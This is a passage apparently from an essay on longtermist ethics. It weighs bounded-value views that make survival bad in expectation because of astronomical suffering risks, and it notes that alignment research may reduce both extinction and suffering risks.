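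A view that limits how good a future can be, but not how bad, can have a similar result. Forethought considers someone who thinks a happy society in our solar system would already be close to the best possible future. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach, so a future that used all of them to create suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the happy society is good. Even a one in 10²² chance of that future would make survival bad in expectation. Anyone who distrusts Tarsney's argument because it relies on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits has the same reason to distrust this one.

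The dispute may also affect people's work less than their theories suggest. When another commenter proposed that growing concern about suffering risks had drawn longtermists away from preventing extinction, Hutchinson answered that the strongest arguments for such risks seemed to her to involve misaligned AI rather than humans holding power. If she is right, some of the same alignment research could reduce both dangers, and a person doing it wouldn't need to know which benefit lasts longer. That question would still matter to someone choosing between, for example, working on a better vaccine and working on a law for digital minds.
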